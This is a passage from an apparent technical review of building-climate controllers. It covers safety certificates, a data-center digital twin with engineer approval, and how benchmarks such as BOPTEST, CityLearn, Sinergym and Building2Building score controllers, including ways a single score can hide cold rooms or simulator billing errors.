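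The constants are also estimates. The study uses the largest change observed between pairs of similar recorded states, but the true maximum could be larger. It measures how well the records cover possible states by the distance from each recorded state to its nearest neighbor, which can't show how far a heat wave outside the records would be from the recorded states. According to the study, the certificate depends on the quality of these estimates and on the conditions they cover.

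The two policies described earlier left the band too often to be certified. PPO had at least one zone outside it in 15.4% of time steps, and SAC in 37.8%. To get the certificate, the team retrained PPO with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort. They report no energy use for the certified policy, but the earlier PPO policy saved very little energy, so the certified one may well save nothing.

### A digital twin and a human check

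There is much less evidence from real equipment. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba that combines projection with two other checks. The system has a library of trained policies and a digital twin, a simulation updated with live sensor data. At each step, the policies propose commands, the twin simulates each one, and the system projects any unsafe command into the safe range. It then picks the best candidate, which an engineer can approve, change or replace with a conservative strategy.

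In case studies on a real data-center cooling system, the team reports energy savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control, with no breach of the site's service commitments. Even this best result is far below Safari's simulated savings, although the sites and the conventional controllers differ.

The twin can catch a bad command that a simple limit would allow, but only if it models the harm. If the projection relies on the same twin, the twin's errors affect both checks. The published procedure does not list a step for simulating a command again after projection changes it. Zhang and colleagues warn that projection can lower performance, and prefer to test whole policies in the twin before deployment.

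Of the three checks, only the engineer's review does not depend on the twin's limits being complete, although the engineer still relies on the twin's predictions. Such a review suits a cooling plant, where several minutes pass between commands. A tokamak controller that sends 10,000 commands a second leaves no time for a person or a long simulation, so a shield there would need a calculation as fast as the one-line projection formula and a plasma model accurate enough to trust.

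## How test frameworks score building controllers

Engineers usually test a reward, a limit or a shield in a simulated building. Most studies use their own choice of building, weather and baseline controller, so a reported saving depends on those choices as well as on the method.

The choice of baseline alone can change the size of a result several times over. In *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings*, Shieh and Fu (2026) built a controller for the Smart Buildings Challenge, the competition that Chen and colleagues used to compare penalties with hard limits. The controller starts from a simple heat model of each room, based on the floor plan, and corrects the model as readings arrive. Shieh and Fu ran it and three conventional controllers on the same 18 simulated scenarios, where a lower score is better. Fu wrote the two conventional controllers that follow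 Guideline 36.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | New controller's score (0.0050) is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| PID rules supplied by the organizers | 0.0341 | 85% |
| Basic version of ASHRAE Guideline 36 | 0.0074 | 33% |
| Guideline 36, partly tuned on the public leaderboard | 0.0055 | 10% |

A shared emulator removes this freedom. It is a building simulator that gives every team the same control interface, weather, built-in baseline and calculation of results. The best known is BOPTEST, on which Liebeskind and colleagues ran their heat-pump experiment. *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control Algorithms in Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST)* (2023) describes the baseline controller in each model, whose setpoints or individual commands a team can override. The software runs in containers, which package a program with everything it needs, so it should behave the same way on another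 computer.

Teams that use the same test framework can still choose different buildings, software versions and indicators. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) used BOPTEST version 0.1.0 and judged a heat pump on electricity cost and discomfort. Shieh and Fu used version 0.9.0 on an office floor and reported energy, discomfort and air quality.

Teams can also tune a controller to the scenarios used to score it. Shieh and Fu used an automatic search to set their controller's constants, which improved the scores on all 18 scenarios in one set and lowered the set's average score by 2.4%. On a second set with harsher weather, the same constants made the average 4.1% worse, mainly because of one building.

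### BOPTEST's indicators

IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, published by an international association for building simulation, defines the quantities that BOPTEST calculates for every building:

| Indicator | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal discomfort | Σ_z ∫ s_z dt / N | K h per zone |
| Air-quality discomfort | Σ_z ∫ max(0, CO₂ − limit) dt / N | ppm h per zone |
| Energy | Σ_i ∫ P_i dt / A | kWh/m² |
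| Cost | Σ_i ∫ p_i·P_i dt / A | $/m² |
| Emissions | Σ_i ∫ e_i·P_i dt / A | kg CO₂/m² |
| Peak demand | highest 15-minute average of Σ_i P_i, divided by A | kW/m² |
| Computing time | average of t_c / T_s | none |

Here s_z is the number of degrees by which zone z lies outside its comfort band, N is the number of zones, P_i is the power drawn by machine i, and A is the floor area. p_i and e_i are the price and emissions per kilowatt-hour. t_c is the time the controller takes to compute a command, and T_s is the length of the step. BOPTEST calculates separate peaks for electricity, gas and district heating. The documentation gives the air-quality unit as ppm h per square meter, but the formula averages over zones.

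In Shieh and Fu's all-electric office with a constant electricity price, a controller that improved energy, cost and emissions had in effect improved only one indicator. The cost formula has no demand charge, so an owner who pays one would have to add it using the peak indicator.

A controller's average computing time can look excellent even when some of its commands arrive late. If a controller with five-minute steps takes six minutes on one step in a hundred and almost no time on the others, its average ratio of computing time to step length is about 0.012, but one command in a hundred arrives late.

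### What a kelvin-hour total hides

A room that is 4 K too cold for one hour has the same thermal discomfort as a room that is 1 K too cold for four hours. Other measures rank the two differently:

| Measure | 4 K for one hour | 1 K for four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Kelvin-hours | 4 | 4 |
| Time outside the band | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Largest deviation | 4 K | 1 K |
| Squared deviation | 16 K² h | 4 K² h |

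The first room scores better on time outside the band, although most people would probably prefer the second. *SINERGYM* objects to the percentage of time outside the band for this reason and recommends the average violation instead. However, both rooms average 0.17 K over a day, so the average doesn't penalize the short, severe episode either. Reporting the largest deviation alongside the kelvin-hours would distinguish them. IBPSA's *Appendix* includes the largest deviation, the time outside the band and the number of excursions in a wider set of candidate measures, but none of these is a core indicator.

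### Grid indicators in CityLearn

CityLearn simulates groups of buildings and is mainly for testing how they can shift their electricity use. Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues (2024), in *CityLearn v2*, describe its current version, in which each building is a single zone and a neural network predicts the indoor temperature. Its indicators include cost, emissions and comfort, but the distinctive ones describe the shape of the whole district's load. *MERLIN* (2023) uses three of them:

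- The average daily peak is the highest load of each day, averaged over all days.
- Ramping is Σ|E_t − E_(t−1)|, the sum of all changes in load E from one step to the next. Abrupt changes strain the grid.
- The load factor is a month's average load divided by its highest load. CityLearn reports one minus this value, so that lower is better.

Suppose three districts each use 8 kWh over four hours:

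| Hourly load (kWh) | Peak | Ramping | 1 − load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 1, 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.33 |

An energy indicator alone would rate all three equal, and only ramping separates the last two.

An early CityLearn competition gave equal weight to five metrics, according to *A Centralised Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2020): the yearly peak, the average daily peak, ramping, one minus the load factor, and total consumption. The organizers scaled the result so that a rule-based controller scored 1, and lower was better. All the metrics except total consumption reward a smoother load. If each metric is divided by the rule-based controller's value, a controller that uses 10% more electricity but improves each of the other four metrics by 5% scores (1.10 + 4 × 0.95)/5 = 0.98, which beats the baseline.

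### Sinergym

Sinergym uses detailed EnergyPlus models and offers 87 ready-made scenarios built from four buildings. It randomly varies the outdoor temperature to keep a policy from memorizing one recorded year of weather. It returns the energy and comfort parts of the reward separately, so a user can see which one improved.

In a simulated data-center example, PPO earned the highest reward of three learning algorithms. TD3 saved considerably more energy in March, September, October and December, but PPO generally controlled the temperature better. Ranking the algorithms only by energy saved in those months would put TD3 first.

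### One weight for thousands of buildings

*Building2Building*, published in July 2026, has 6,000 simulated buildings of six types. Its reward is

r = −(1/(Z·τ_T)) Σ (T_z − T_z*)² − w_E·E/τ_E,

where E is energy use per square meter and w_E the energy weight. The designers set τ_T to 1, because a degree means the same in every building. For τ_E they use the average energy per step of a rule-based controller in that type of building and climate. Using as much energy as the rules therefore costs w_E in every building. At w_E = 0.5, that is equivalent to a deviation of 0.71 K in every zone, since 0.71² is about 0.5.

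The team trained PPO policies at weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 and found that one weight does not give the same trade-off everywhere. In medium offices, the temperature deviations barely changed with the weight. In small offices, the policy switched off the heating and cooling at high weights.

The formula suggests this is because scaling equalizes the energy penalty across buildings, which still differ in how far their temperatures drift when heating and cooling are off. At w_E = 5, switching everything off scores better than holding the target exactly with the rule-based controller's energy use, provided the rooms stay within about 2.2 K of the target. Even with scaling, the team had to check the weight by trial, and it kept 0.5 for its standard tasks because no policy in its small test set collapsed at that weight.

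The benchmark also divides each policy's total reward by that of the rule-based controller, so a value below 1 means the policy beat the rules. This makes buildings easier to compare, but the result can depend heavily on the season. When PPO only had to hold a constant temperature in single-family houses, it beat the rules in all eight test houses in one season and none in the other.

### Several indicators or one score

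BOPTEST leaves the ranking to the reader. Shieh and Fu used it to compare four versions of their controller on a five-zone office floor. The versions started from either the floor plan or general values, and either learned from incoming data or did not. These are the results for two weeks of peak heating:

| Version | Discomfort (K h per zone) | Energy (kWh/m²) | Excess CO₂ (ppm h per zone) |
|---|---|---|---|
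| Floor plan, learning | 2.81 | 1.434 | 913 |
| Floor plan, no learning | 2.27 | 1.511 | 2,405 |
| General values, learning | 3.68 | 1.413 | 272 |
| General values, no learning | 1.68 | 1.527 | 1,287 |
| Building's own controller | 11.84 | 1.790 | 0 |

All four versions did better than the building's own controller on comfort and energy but worse on air quality. The first version's excess CO₂ was modest, at 913 ppm h over two weeks, which is equivalent to exceeding the limit by 100 ppm for about nine hours. This happened even though the team had added a rule to control CO₂. Some of the energy saving may have come from bringing in less outdoor air, but the experiment did not measure this effect separately.

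The version that scores best on a weighted sum of energy and discomfort depends on the weight. In this office, which has about 1,660 m² of floor space, the version with general values and learning scores best if avoiding one kelvin-hour of discomfort per zone is worth less than 40 kWh. The version with the floor plan and learning scores best between 40 and 137 kWh, and the version with general values and no learning scores best above 137 kWh.

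The version with the floor plan and no learning does not score best under any weighting of energy and discomfort, although no other version beats it on both. It uses the least energy of the versions that keep discomfort within 2.3 K h per zone, so an owner with that limit would choose it. A trade-off curve, which plots energy against discomfort, still shows it as an option.

Researchers can draw such a curve by running each controller at several weights, as Liebeskind and colleagues did. If one controller's curve shows less energy at every level of discomfort, it is better whatever comfort is worth. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on the price of comfort. Nweye and colleagues report four points for a learned controller that cools a simulated building. They changed only its penalty for cooling below the target temperature:

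| Penalty for overcooling | Electricity (kWh) | Discomfort (K h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384.8 | 201.8 |
| 3 | 373.0 | 195.7 |
| 6 | 352.5 | 315.9 |
| 12 | 338.1 | 399.6 |

A penalty of 3 results in less electricity use and less discomfort than a penalty of 1. Raising the penalty from 1 to 12 cuts electricity use by 12% but almost doubles discomfort, so a study that reported only electricity would make 12 look best.

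Curves become hard to read with more than two or three indicators, and a competition needs one number to pick a winner. But a controller can then improve its score by neglecting anything that number leaves out. The Smart Buildings Challenge does not penalize cold rooms in an empty building. In a simulated January in Fairbanks, Alaska, Shieh and Fu's controller let one empty zone fall to −30.3 °C, which would freeze pipes in a real building. It used 149 MWh of boiler heat, compared with 396 MWh for the PID baseline. Giving the controller a 5 °C target for empty rooms worsened its average score by 0.7 to 5.1%, depending on the set of scenarios.

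The competition's simulator also had a billing error. It charged for gas according to the hot-water setpoint, while the heating coils drew heat at the actual temperature of the water tank, so a controller with a low setpoint received free heat. Shieh and Fu found that a version of their controller that exploited the error scored 22.1% better, but they did not submit it.

### Costs without an indicator

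BOPTEST's core indicators omit five costs that matter to building operators:

| Cost | Nearest measure available |
|---|---|
| Switching wear | IBPSA's wider set includes equipment running time, which does not count starts |
| Humidity | OpenModelica's documentation lists humidity as a signal that a BOPTEST model can supply for an indicator |
| Occupant complaints | A CityLearn study counts simulated changes to the thermostat |
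| Sensor faults | IBPSA's wider set includes the relative change in performance when a fault occurs |
| Operators taking back control | None in IBPSA's core or wider set |

Users can program extra indicators in BOPTEST and write their own rewards in Sinergym, but their results are then comparable only with those of teams that adopt the same additions. Nweye and colleagues list humidity and indoor air quality as possible future additions to CityLearn.

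CityLearn's simulated occupants come closest to a measure of complaints. The model gives the probability that someone changes the thermostat as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + b·T))),

where T is the indoor temperature and a and b come from smart-thermostat records. In a simulation of ten Montreal homes, the utility lowered the thermostats by 1.1 °C for three or four hours when the grid was short of power. Electricity use in those hours fell by about 17% on average, even though some occupants turned the heating back up, and the learning controllers reduced the number of such changes over the course of training.

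These simulated occupants react only to temperature. In one of the underlying datasets, 7 of 20 people showed no link between raising the thermostat and any measured indoor or outdoor condition. The method builds its model from homes where a link exists, so it would never test a controller against a simulated occupant who complains about a draft.

### Simulated and field savings

Field results are less consistent than simulated ones. *Building2Building* cites a 2025 review of more than one hundred field deployments, in which Khabbazi and colleagues found inconsistent savings and little reporting of integration costs. Field trials that control only part of a building can also overstate savings.

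Integrating a controller into a building can cost more than the controller saves. Developers using BOPTEST rate their own installation effort, and BOPTEST calculates the most a controller could cost and still pay for itself in five years. For a controller that saves $2,000 a year, the limit is $10,000. The limit is based on simulated savings, so any error in them carries over to it.

One reason for a gap is that simulators differ from real buildings and from each other. Shieh and Fu fitted the constants that turn a floor plan into a heat model on the competition's simulator, then used them unchanged in BOPTEST. In typical heating weather, the version of the controller that could not learn used 39% more energy than the version that could, and caused 2.5 times as much discomfort. The constants made the controller overestimate how quickly the outer rooms lose heat.

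Simulators can also supply information that a real building lacks. Nweye and colleagues note that live solar measurements often cost money and that heating and cooling loads are hard to measure without a detailed model of the building. They recommend CityLearn for quick comparisons between controllers and more detailed simulators for studies that depend on absolute energy or cost figures.

Policies trained in simulation can work on real equipment. *Building2Building* cites a 2019 study that moved policies directly from a calibrated EnergyPlus model to a real building, and the Madrid heat-pump controller also ran without retraining. Neither example shows that the simulated savings carried over to real equipment, and the Swiss house trial by Shi and Jones could not establish whether they do.
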